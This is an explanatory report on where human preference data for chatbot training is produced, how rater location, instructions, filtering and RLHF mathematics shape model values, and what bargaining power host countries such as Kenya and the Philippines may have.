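# Where AI Preference Data Is Made: Effects on Model Values and on the Bargaining Power of Host Countries

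## How ratings by paid workers enter a model

Preference data records which of two or more AI model outputs a person judged better. Chatbot developers use it late in training to steer a model toward answers that people find helpful and away from answers they find harmful. Much of it comes from raters, who are paid to compare, score, write or attack model outputs. Many raters work for outside companies in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela.

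Where the raters live might matter in two ways. Their judgments could carry local values into a model used worldwide, and the government of a country that hosts enough of the work (the host state) could perhaps win better terms from the firms that buy it. Both possibilities depend on how models are trained, because raters can shift a model's values only through the data their choices produce, and the host state has little to bargain with if developers can do without that data. Raters belong to a wider class of data workers, which also includes people who label images and people who moderate social media. Labeling a pedestrian in a photograph produces no preference data, though accounts of the industry often treat these jobs as one.

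### From a click to a score

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but also prone to reproduce whatever the collection contained, including abuse and falsehoods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to correct this tendency. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its outline became the standard one.

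A worker reads a prompt, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with a parent, and two answers from the model, then clicks on the better answer. The software stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts.

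The developer then fits a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Here r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards of the two outputs and σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the probability p that a rater picks X is 50%. If r(X) is higher by 1, p is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The difference in rewards equals ln(p/(1−p)), the log odds that a rater picks X. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences count, because adding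 the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Being chosen doesn't show that an answer is good, since it may be the less bad of two poor ones.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters play no part in this step. InstructGPT went through it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the earlier rankings governed the scores of answers that nobody had rated. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so the choice of raters matters there too.

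### Who rates: an invented example

The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It affects which answers raters choose, but the model has to give each answer one score for everybody.

Suppose that raters in group A prefer output X to output Y 70% of the time, and raters in group B only 30% of the time. If 80% of the ratings come from group A, X wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of comparisons, and the fitted reward difference is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 in favor of X. If group B supplies the 80% instead, X wins 38% and the difference is −0.49, so the reward favors Y even though neither group's preferences have changed.

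Many projects collect several ratings per item and keep the majority choice. If three raters drawn independently from the pool vote on each item, and each picks X with probability p, then X wins with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p). When p is 0.62, X wins about 68% of the time.

| Share of ratings from group A | X wins, single ratings | Reward difference | X wins, majority of three | Reward difference |
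|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | +0.49 | 68% | +0.74 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 38% | −0.49 | 32% | −0.74 |

A pool with no one from group B would give a difference of 0.85 on single ratings. So when a fifth of the ratings come from group B, majority voting moves the result most of the way to what group A alone would have produced.

When raters compare only two outputs, the one chosen more often always gets the higher reward, a classical result that *Differential Voting* (2026) restates. With more outputs, the one that most raters rank first can get a lower reward than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair comes up equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats each alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank X first, Y second and Z last, while 40% rank Y first, Z second and X last.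 X beats each rival 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for an average of 70%, so Y gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer X. X overtakes Y only when more than two thirds of raters favor X. A country's influence therefore depends on which other outputs are compared, as well as on its share of the ratings.

### How a small difference in reward becomes behavior

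Reinforcement learning can amplify or weaken the raters' preferences. Developers do not usually maximize reward alone, because the model would then drift into odd text that scores well. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the best policy under this penalty, which produces an answer with probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

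Under that formula, the same ratings can change a model's output a lot or a little, depending on β and the reference model. In the invented example, if the reference model produces X and Y equally often and β is 1, the trained model produces X 62% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.1 instead, it produces X more than 99% of the time. If β is 1 but the reference model produces Y nine times as often as X, training raises X's frequency only from 10% to about 15%.

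*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and the developer applies no penalty for departing from the reference model, the optimal model gives that answer every time. The paper calls this disappearance of minority views preference collapse. It also shows that the penalty introduces its own distortion by passing on the reference model's leanings, even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. These results apply to fully optimized models, and developers can stop training earlier, but they still make it hard to infer the rater population from a finished model's opinions.

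### Demonstrations, safety labels and attacks

Comparisons feed the reward model. Raters produce other material too, and it enters training elsewhere.

Demonstrations are answers that raters write themselves. Before any reinforcement learning, developers use them in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's demonstration set had about 13,000 training prompts. A rater's vocabulary and tone can pass fairly directly into the model through demonstrations, whereas raters who compare answers can only favor wording the model has already produced.

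A safety label marks a text as harmful, or as harmful in a specific way. Developers use these labels to train filters that screen text entering or leaving a model, to guide refusals, and to evaluate models. For evaluation, InstructGPT's raters flagged sexual content, violence and denigration of protected groups. The team had earlier asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because answering required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text.

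Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can record and correct the failure. A successful attack trains nothing by itself. The developer has to turn it into a comparison in which the safe reply wins, a demonstration of a good refusal, or a test item. Mixing the results with ordinary data can cause problems. One widely used Anthropic dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues examined, combines comparisons that reward helpfulness with comparisons that reward not complying with harmful requests. A single reward model fitted to both gets no information about which standard each rater applied.

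### From developer to worker, and four filters on the way

Most developers recruit raters through a vendor, a company that finds and manages them, either as an employer or through an online platform. The vendor may subcontract part of the work, often to a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm that already runs call centers or back offices for foreign clients. The worker may know only the last company in the chain. OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, for which Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, managed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

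Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer and vendor adjust the instructions early on, and the buyer discards more of the first batches than of later ones. Comparisons work best when the answers come from the same family of models that the developer is about to train, so stored comparisons lose value with each new model.

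Several decisions that the worker does not make affect how their judgment enters the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the selection of raters, their instructions, the validation of their answers and the aggregation of their votes. This section groups these decisions slightly differently and adds the rest of training, for a total of four filters.

OpenAI screened candidate raters for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. It then hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters did. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of the training 69.6% of the time. Swapping individuals within this pool therefore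 changed little, but the pool was small and neither comparison was between raters from different countries.

**What they are told.** OpenAI, rather than its raters, chose which values took priority. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Coyne distinguishes three roles that instructions can give a rater. A rater may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases ("Which best fits company policy?"), supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise some authority as a representative of the public. Local values are an error to remove if the developer wants only to extend its own judgment, but they are what it is looking for if it wants representatives. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

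Vendors may also influence the ratings. In the NVIDIA data, raters under Scale AI gave many firm verdicts, while Translated's raters clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also note that Translated's prompts may have been easier, which could also explain the difference.

NVIDIA collected three to five ratings per item on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. If three raters in one country score a pair −2, −2 and −1, and two raters in another country both score it 2, this procedure drops the second country's ratings, averages the first country's and rounds the result to −2. Wang and colleagues report very high inter-rater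 agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, and credit it partly to this filtering. The figure therefore isn't evidence that raters agreed before the filtering.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how this kind of filtering affects a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the items. They then fine-tuned seven models on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating cut measured toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. That last method leaves far less data to train on, which may explain much of its smaller effect. But averaging and majority voting both produce one verdict per item, so the amount of data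 alone probably does not explain the gap between them. In a separate test, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the one between keeping every rating and majority voting.

Keeping only the majority label also discards how close the vote was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links this loss to overconfidence in a classifier that separates hateful from merely offensive posts, specifically on posts where raters disagreed. The paper only hypothesizes that the same happens in reward models, and its three raters per post were too few to distinguish a real difference in values from a misreading.

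In the later stages of training, developers combine human comparisons with demonstrations, the KL penalty, AI feedback (judgments by another model instead of a person) and automatically checked rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pre-training objective to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tests. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, so even an outsider with access to every human rating could not tell how much those ratings influenced a model.

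### When hosting the work gives a country leverage

A group can influence a reward model without having bargaining power. In the invented example, group A decides the sign of the reward difference, but if group A walked out, the developer would suffer only if it wanted that group's judgment in particular. A host state has leverage when a developer or vendor would lose more by refusing its terms than by agreeing to them, which depends on four conditions.

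- **The country's share of the work.** The relevant share is of a particular kind of work. A country with few raters overall may still supply most of the fluent speakers of one language.
- **The time it takes to replace that work.** A large share is worth little if a vendor can recruit and train substitutes elsewhere within days. Because comparisons go stale, a gap of several weeks in the middle of a contract could hurt.
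- **What a stoppage would cost the country itself.** Workers lose wages at once and local firms lose contracts, perhaps for good. A government that cannot bear those losses for longer than the developer can wait has a weak threat.
- **Whether its law can reach the foreign firm.** The subcontractor has local staff and premises, so a court can enforce an order against it. The developer may have neither in the country, and no contract with the workers. Unless the law makes the developer answerable for what happens further down the chain, a ruling may bind only the company with the least money and the least say over the terms.

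## Where the raters are: company disclosures and workforce surveys

A country's influence on a reward model depends on its share of the ratings, and its bargaining power depends partly on its share of the work. Both shares are hard to find out. Developers have sometimes described the people who rated a particular model, usually in a research paper, but these descriptions cover few models and most date from before 2025. Unions and researchers have tried to count data workers from outside the companies. Their counts are newer, but they mix raters with content moderators and people who label images.

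### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI gave the fullest of the early descriptions in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. It kept its team of raters to about 40 people so that the researchers could stay in close contact with a small group doing the task full-time. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They first flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political passages, and then ranked several model outputs. OpenAI compared the flags and the rankings with its researchers' own, with a cutoff of 75% agreement for each. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 6. OpenAI applied all these cutoffs loosely. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI added this question because it wanted a team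 that could recognize offense in many settings but could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

Two of the four parts therefore measured agreement with OpenAI's staff. A Filipino or Bangladeshi candidate who disagreed with them about what is offensive was less likely to get the job, so the raters' nationality is a weaker guide to their judgments than it would be in a random sample from the same countries.

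OpenAI also sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 people answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for 5% each. Here, 22% is about four people and 5% is one. If the whole team numbered 40, Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% of it, if none of the nonrespondents were Filipino, to more than 60%, if all of them were. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree.

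The survey asked about raters' nationality, not where they lived. Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, yet only 39% of the answers were American or Filipino, and no other nationality in the table belongs to either region. OpenAI may have counted Bangladesh, which geographers usually place in South Asia, as part of Southeast Asia. That would fit with about half of the respondents giving their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Some raters may also have lived outside their home countries.

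Filipino workers rated text for OpenAI before InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar optional survey in which 30% of the answers were Filipino, although the accompanying text describes the raters as more likely to be White and American.

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Raters whom OpenAI hired without screening agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the screening test did not produce a team with unusually uniform views. OpenAI also split the team into five groups, held out each in turn, and found that the reward model was only slightly less accurate on raters left out of its training. A split by nationality would have tested more directly whether location matters, but the largest national groups had perhaps four people each, too few to prove much. To save money, OpenAI had only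 one person rate most comparisons, so for most items nobody can check whether Filipino and American raters would have chosen differently.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", rather than with human values in general. They described several influences on the model. The raters supplied demonstrations and choices. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and the dataset was more than 96% English. OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward OpenAI's own networks. Moving the rating work to another country would have changed only the raters' demonstrations and choices.

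### Anthropic's American crowdworkers

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it collected about 80% of its data from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and hired the rest of its raters through Upwork. The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce and judged its data to be of considerably lower quality, but they relied on spot checks and did no systematic study. Elsewhere in the project, their spot checks looked mainly at how well people wrote and how varied their conversations were. If they judged the international workers the same way, the verdict may have had more to do with English prose than with the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

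Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen its raters for agreement with its staff, and it largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers later judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The raters' own views could therefore affect the data more than in InstructGPT, and the raters all came from a single country.

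Early in the project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. At that rate, five workers could account for a fifth of a dataset, so a country's share of the raters may be far from its share of the ratings. Anthropic chose the workers it kept on largely from this group, and it surveyed both the general pool (115 responses) and the selected workers (28). The questions covered gender, age, ethnicity, education, sexual orientation and disability, but the published results don't include nationality or where in the country people lived. About 82% of the general pool and 68% of the selected workers were White.

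For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. They made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from about 50 people. After each turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, though Anthropic again gave no definition of harm. Anthropic used these choices as preference data to train a reward model for harmlessness. The paper's demographic survey has the same 115 respondents and figures as the general pool in Bai and colleagues' paper, so the two papers apparently report a single survey. Because Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, it could not check whether different kinds of people attacked the model differently.

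Even within one country, these workers often disagreed. Anthropic had three other workers rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks had been. Agreement among these raters and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Any comparison between countries would have to distinguish national differences from this disagreement among Americans.

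The restriction to one country was partly for convenience, and it continued after these early papers. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study with 3,236 hours of paid work, all the participants lived in the United States "for logistical reasons". They were 55% White, 24% Black and 13% Hispanic, which made them more ethnically varied than Anthropic's workers. Such a study can compare judgments between groups of Americans but not between countries.

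### Meta's vendors and borrowed data

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta selected the people who compared answers for its chat models, but not which countries they lived in. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons through vendors, in weekly batches. Candidates took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics and some on ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. The third compared candidates' answers to 31 questions with those of Meta's team, and candidates passed if they agreed on more than 26. The fourth asked for written answers to at least six prompts. Like OpenAI, Meta selected people who already judged answers much as its staff did, or who could learn to.

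Meta observed that demonstration data from different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different performance in the finished model. It did not say whether the cause was the workers' backgrounds, their training or the vendors' quality checks.

Meta also drew on comparisons that other organizations had collected, which together outnumbered its own.

| Source of comparisons | Number | What is public about the people who made them |
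|---|---|---|
| Meta's own collection | 1,418,091 | Worked through vendors; no countries in the account of their selection |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | Users of a question-and-answer website |
| OpenAI's summarization data | 176,625 | OpenAI contractors; 30% Filipino in an optional survey |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 166,353 | Mostly crowdworkers based in the United States |
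| Three smaller datasets | 121,354 | Mixed |

These numbers are not the weights each source had in training, because Meta combined the data in different proportions for its helpfulness and safety reward models. But it used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data for the safety model. The judgments of a few dozen prolific American crowdworkers, who were given no definition of "harmful", therefore helped train the safety reward model for another company's chatbot. Even if Meta had published the location of every person its vendors hired, these raters would not have been included.

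### What developers disclose now

Since 2023, an academic project called the Foundation Model Transparency Index has graded developers on what they make public, giving one point for each of 100 indicators. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had an indicator for the location of data laborers, a group that includes raters. A developer earned the point by giving a reasonable best-effort description, by country, of where people worked in each phase of making its data. A separate indicator covered wages.

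*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score on its data labor indicators rose from 17% in the first edition to 50% in the second. Most of this apparent progress came about because more of the developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, did not use data labor from outside their own organizations and so had nothing to disclose. Among the 11 developers that had not ruled out using such labor, the average was 36%. Only one company that acknowledged using outside workers, Stability AI, disclosed what it paid them.

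*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the indicators. One question now covers how a developer pays the people behind its five largest sources of human-made data, where they are, and what labor protections they have. Combining these topics suits a general index but makes location harder to track from year to year, because a company that discloses its raters' countries but not their pay has not fully answered the question. The index scored 13 companies, seven from reports they submitted and six from material the team gathered.

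The average total was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The new indicators and the different set of companies could explain part of the fall, and a total score doesn't show whether a company disclosed where its raters live. Still, among the six companies that the index has scored every time, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. These are the two companies that had published detailed accounts of how they screened raters. Wan and colleagues found training data to be one of the most opaque subjects, and they do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many such topics.

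New laws have done little to fill this gap. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that had not, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what happens after a model's release, such as clearer usage policies. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training-data transparency, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, how many data points there are, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. It does not require developers to disclose where the people who rated or labeled the data are located.

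NVIDIA reported that its HelpSteer3-Preference raters came from 77 countries and regions, which shows that a developer can publish more than this. But the total does not give each country's share, so the raters could be spread evenly or come almost entirely from one country. NVIDIA was also describing a dataset it had released for others to use, which is easier than disclosing details of the private data behind a commercial model.

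### Vendors and where they have their headquarters

Developers seldom name the companies that supply their raters, so outsiders have had to compile the list themselves. Silva did this in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 review for SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies. Drawing on press reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications, the review linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers of human data work. Amazon had 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. These add up to 48, which means many suppliers must serve more than one of the companies. Silva expects the list to be incomplete because it relies on public information. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used.

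The list includes BPO firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, and online platforms, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI. The boundary between the two isn't sharp. Silva puts Appen among the BPO firms, but Appen called its workers "contributors" in its reply to SOMO, the same word Scale AI uses for the independent contractors on its Remotasks platform.

Developers and other clients can also reach vendors through the big cloud services. Amazon recommends Cogito, iMerit and Quadrant, among others, on its cloud marketplace. Google's cloud business partners with Labelbox, which owns the platform Alignerr. Microsoft has long hosted a system that connects to the workforces of Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. These arrangements may put two or three companies between the firm that trains a model and the person who rates its answers.

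Twenty of the 30 vendors have their headquarters in the United States, and nearly all are in rich countries. But headquarters are a poor guide to where the work happens, as Silva points out, because many of these companies recruit around the world. Amazon, for example, promotes Mechanical Turk to cloud customers as a workforce of more than 500,000 independent contractors worldwide. Anthropic used it to hire only Americans, so the client's choice of filter determined where the raters were.

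Work for large technology companies also doesn't always go to poorer countries. Several of the cases Silva collected involve workers who helped improve chatbots or other generative models, and the clearest of these are in rich countries. In 2025, GlobalLogic workers in the United States were improving Google's Gemini models and its AI-written search features, and Appen workers in the United States had trained an earlier version of Gemini. Staff in Covalen's Dublin offices did AI training, among other services, for Meta. The workers in Silva's example from the Philippines were labeling data for Google's self-driving car division. A handful of press reports can't establish a general pattern, since journalists find workers where workers complain or organize. But the Philippine case is evidence only that data work is done in a poorer country, not that preference data is produced there.

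Any such list also goes out of date quickly. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google soon said it would stop using Scale AI, and other clients ended their contracts. A list that included Scale AI's workers in a given country as part of Google's supply chain would have been wrong within weeks.

### Counts of workers in Africa

Identifying companies through their workers gives a different picture from starting with the big clients. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked for seven months with the African Content Moderators Union. Members listed companies that had employed data workers, and the team searched the companies' websites for their offices, headquarters and clients. Of the 17 firms they identified, six had headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Only ten had active operations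 in Africa at the time, and these covered 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

The figure of 43 countries measures how widely the firms operate, not how many people in each country do data work or rate the outputs of language models. A country with thousands of workers would count the same as one with a single small office. Union members explained that BPO firms often describe data work as "call centre services", and that one person may answer customers' calls, label data and moderate posts under the same job title. A search of company websites could therefore miss places where data work is done and include offices that mostly handle calls. Some firms, such as Toloka AI and Sigma AI, have no local offices and send tasks to African workers online, so a map of offices can't show where those workers are.

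The clients also extended well beyond AI developers. Pidoux and colleagues found client information for seven firms, whose clients included car-parts makers, banks, telecommunications companies and retailers as well as Google and Meta.

The team circulated an online questionnaire to workers through the union's network, and 81 responded. Every question was optional. Sixty-seven respondents were unemployed when they answered. Seventy-eight were content moderators, 18 of whom also labeled data, and the other three only labeled data. So at most 21 people, about a quarter of the sample, had done any labeling, and the published results do not separate preference labeling from the labeling of images or other text. Of the 66 who gave their location, 62 were in Kenya, two in Uganda and two in Ethiopia. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, a San Francisco company with operations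 in Nairobi.

Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory and don't claim that it is statistically representative. They knew of no official statistics on data workers anywhere in Africa, so they had no total against which to check their sample. The survey is useful evidence about people who had moderated content for a few firms in Kenya and whom a union could reach, but combining it with the map doesn't show that the conditions it reports apply in 43 countries.

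Of the 67 people who described where they worked, 37 were always on the company's premises, 27 split their time between the office and home, and only three were fully remote. This matters because national law has greater reach where an employer has local premises. But the questionnaire spread through a network of BPO workers, so it would have reached few people who work from home for foreign platforms.

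WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents preliminary results from a newer but even smaller survey of both groups in Kenya, with 57 completed responses. WageIndicator, which compiles pay data, designed the survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association and distributed it while workers were losing their jobs after Meta ended a contract with Sama. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. Respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. The survey measured pay, paid and unpaid hours, exhaustion and worry about the future.

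WageIndicator acknowledges the survey's timing as a limitation. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, as one would expect during mass layoffs, and people in trouble may have been more willing to answer. The association has about 1,100 members, and its vice president estimates that it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. The 57 respondents are a small fraction of either number, and neither number is a count of Kenya's data workers.

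The published results again do not separate raters from people who tag photographs. The two groups might be hard to separate even with better questions. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan worker whom WageIndicator interviewed, had spent eight years in the trade and had both tagged photographs and written prompts for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A census of occupations would count him as one data worker, though only part of his work is relevant to whose judgments enter a language model.

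### The Philippines, India and Venezuela

None of these outside studies surveyed workers in the Philippines, India or Venezuela. For the Philippines, the best numbers in the developers' own papers come from OpenAI's two small surveys, in which Filipinos were 30% of respondents in 2020 and 22% in 2022. These figures show that Filipinos rated model outputs for a leading developer and were more than a token presence on those teams. They don't show a decline, since the projects had different teams and a difference of one or two respondents could explain much of the gap. The InstructGPT survey had one respondent from India and none from Venezuela. Because the team had only about 40 people, the absence of Venezuelans doesn't indicate how much work other developers or vendors sent there.

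A reliable headcount for each country would be a large improvement, but it would not give a country's share of preference data. Suppose one country has 10,000 data workers, 5% of whom rate model outputs, and another has 1,000, 60% of whom do. The second country then has more raters, 600 to the first's 500, although its workforce is a tenth of the size. But if the first country's raters each produce twice as many usable comparisons, the first country supplies more of the data. Individual raters' output can vary by much more than a factor of two, as it did on Anthropic's projects.

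Vendors probably hold most of the missing information. A platform that pays by the task has to record who completed each one and where to send the money, and a BPO firm knows which office handled which contract. A developer could ask for a breakdown of accepted ratings by country in an ordinary contract and publish it without naming workers.

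## Instructions, quality checks and working conditions: documents and workers' accounts

Written rules, tests, reviewers and pay all influence how raters answer, and each can lead raters in different countries to give the same answer. Even a complete list of raters by country would therefore not show how much their own judgment influenced a model. Developers publish few of their rules, so most of what outsiders know comes from one detailed research appendix, a few leaks and the accounts of workers, many of whom did other kinds of data work.

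### What the rules settle

OpenAI published part of the instructions it wrote for the people who evaluated InstructGPT. Raters had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions included examples of each. In one example, outputs had to take account of users around the world, so "football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" need not be the American one. Here a written rule required the perspective that people often expect a diverse workforce to bring. Many of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and might have taken that view anyway, but an all-American team would have had to follow the rule too.

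Other rules were looser. Truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness for most tasks. But raters were to favor the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not meant for a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. OpenAI didn't define "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, it suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Ideas of good service probably vary from place to place, so this test let raters' backgrounds influence choices that the rules didn't settle.

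In a separate test of toxic language, raters used a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 included text that "could be considered toxic by some people". A rater who saw nothing wrong with a sentence was supposed to give it a 1 if others might find it toxic. OpenAI did not specify which people it meant, so a rater in Manila could have had in mind Filipino readers, Americans or the researchers who would see the results.

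An 83-page guide from the vendor Surge AI came to light in July 2025. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that Surge had left it publicly accessible on Google Docs. Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, and its clients include Google and OpenAI. Under the guide, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but it should answer a request for a good joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting. It should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms.

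The guide's introduction told workers that most changes in this version allowed chatbots to do more. It said that workers who were marking things as unsafe that they personally thought were fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Raters were therefore to use their own opinion to check their reading of the rules, but only when that opinion was more permissive. Inc. reports no matching advice for raters who found an answer offensive but saw that the rules allowed it. Raters from more conservative societies would presumably face that situation more often.

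Futurism also noted that the guide barred chatbots from encouraging anything illegal, even though laws differ between countries. A rater in a country that criminalizes sex between men and a rater in one that does not could disagree about what this rule prohibits. Surge told Inc. that the guide was several years old and purely for internal research, although it had been updated in July 2024. The leak alone does not show which chatbots the guide affected. Scale AI had similarly left documents open earlier in 2025, and began restricting access after Business Insider reported it.

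GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose workers rate answers from Google's Gemini, used to tell them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had withdrawn this option and now told raters to judge the parts they understood and note what they did not know. Someone who can't check a medical answer can still compare how clear and confident two answers sound, so the change probably gave style more weight in the ratings.

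| Rule | What it settles | What it leaves to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful" | The usual order of priorities | How large a difference justifies an exception |
| OpenAI: "could be considered toxic by some people" | That other people's reactions count | Which people, and how many |
| Surge AI: medical advice is "always prohibited/never allowed" | That the chatbot declines and refers the user to a professional | Whether a question about, say, a herbal remedy is medical |
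| Surge AI: a joke about gay people must be "not insulting" | That such jokes are acceptable | What counts as an insult |
| Surge AI: label claims of an AI takeover "Unrelated to Safety" | The label | Almost nothing |
| GlobalLogic, before the change: "please skip this task" | That raters without the expertise should not guess | Whether they have the expertise |

Raters' local values can affect their ratings most in the rows about toxicity and insult, and hardly at all in the row about an AI takeover. A pipeline can therefore leave raters more discretion on one subject than on another, and a country's raters could influence how a model jokes without affecting what it refuses.

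Whether raters follow rules they disagree with also depends on how badly they need the work. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, at an outsourcing firm in Argentina and three platforms operating in Venezuela. They found that the instructions presented the client's view of the world as the normal one. Workers obeyed because their conditions were precarious and they depended on the income, and the software limited them to categories the client had thought of in advance. The fieldwork came before ChatGPT and covered data work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about preference data.

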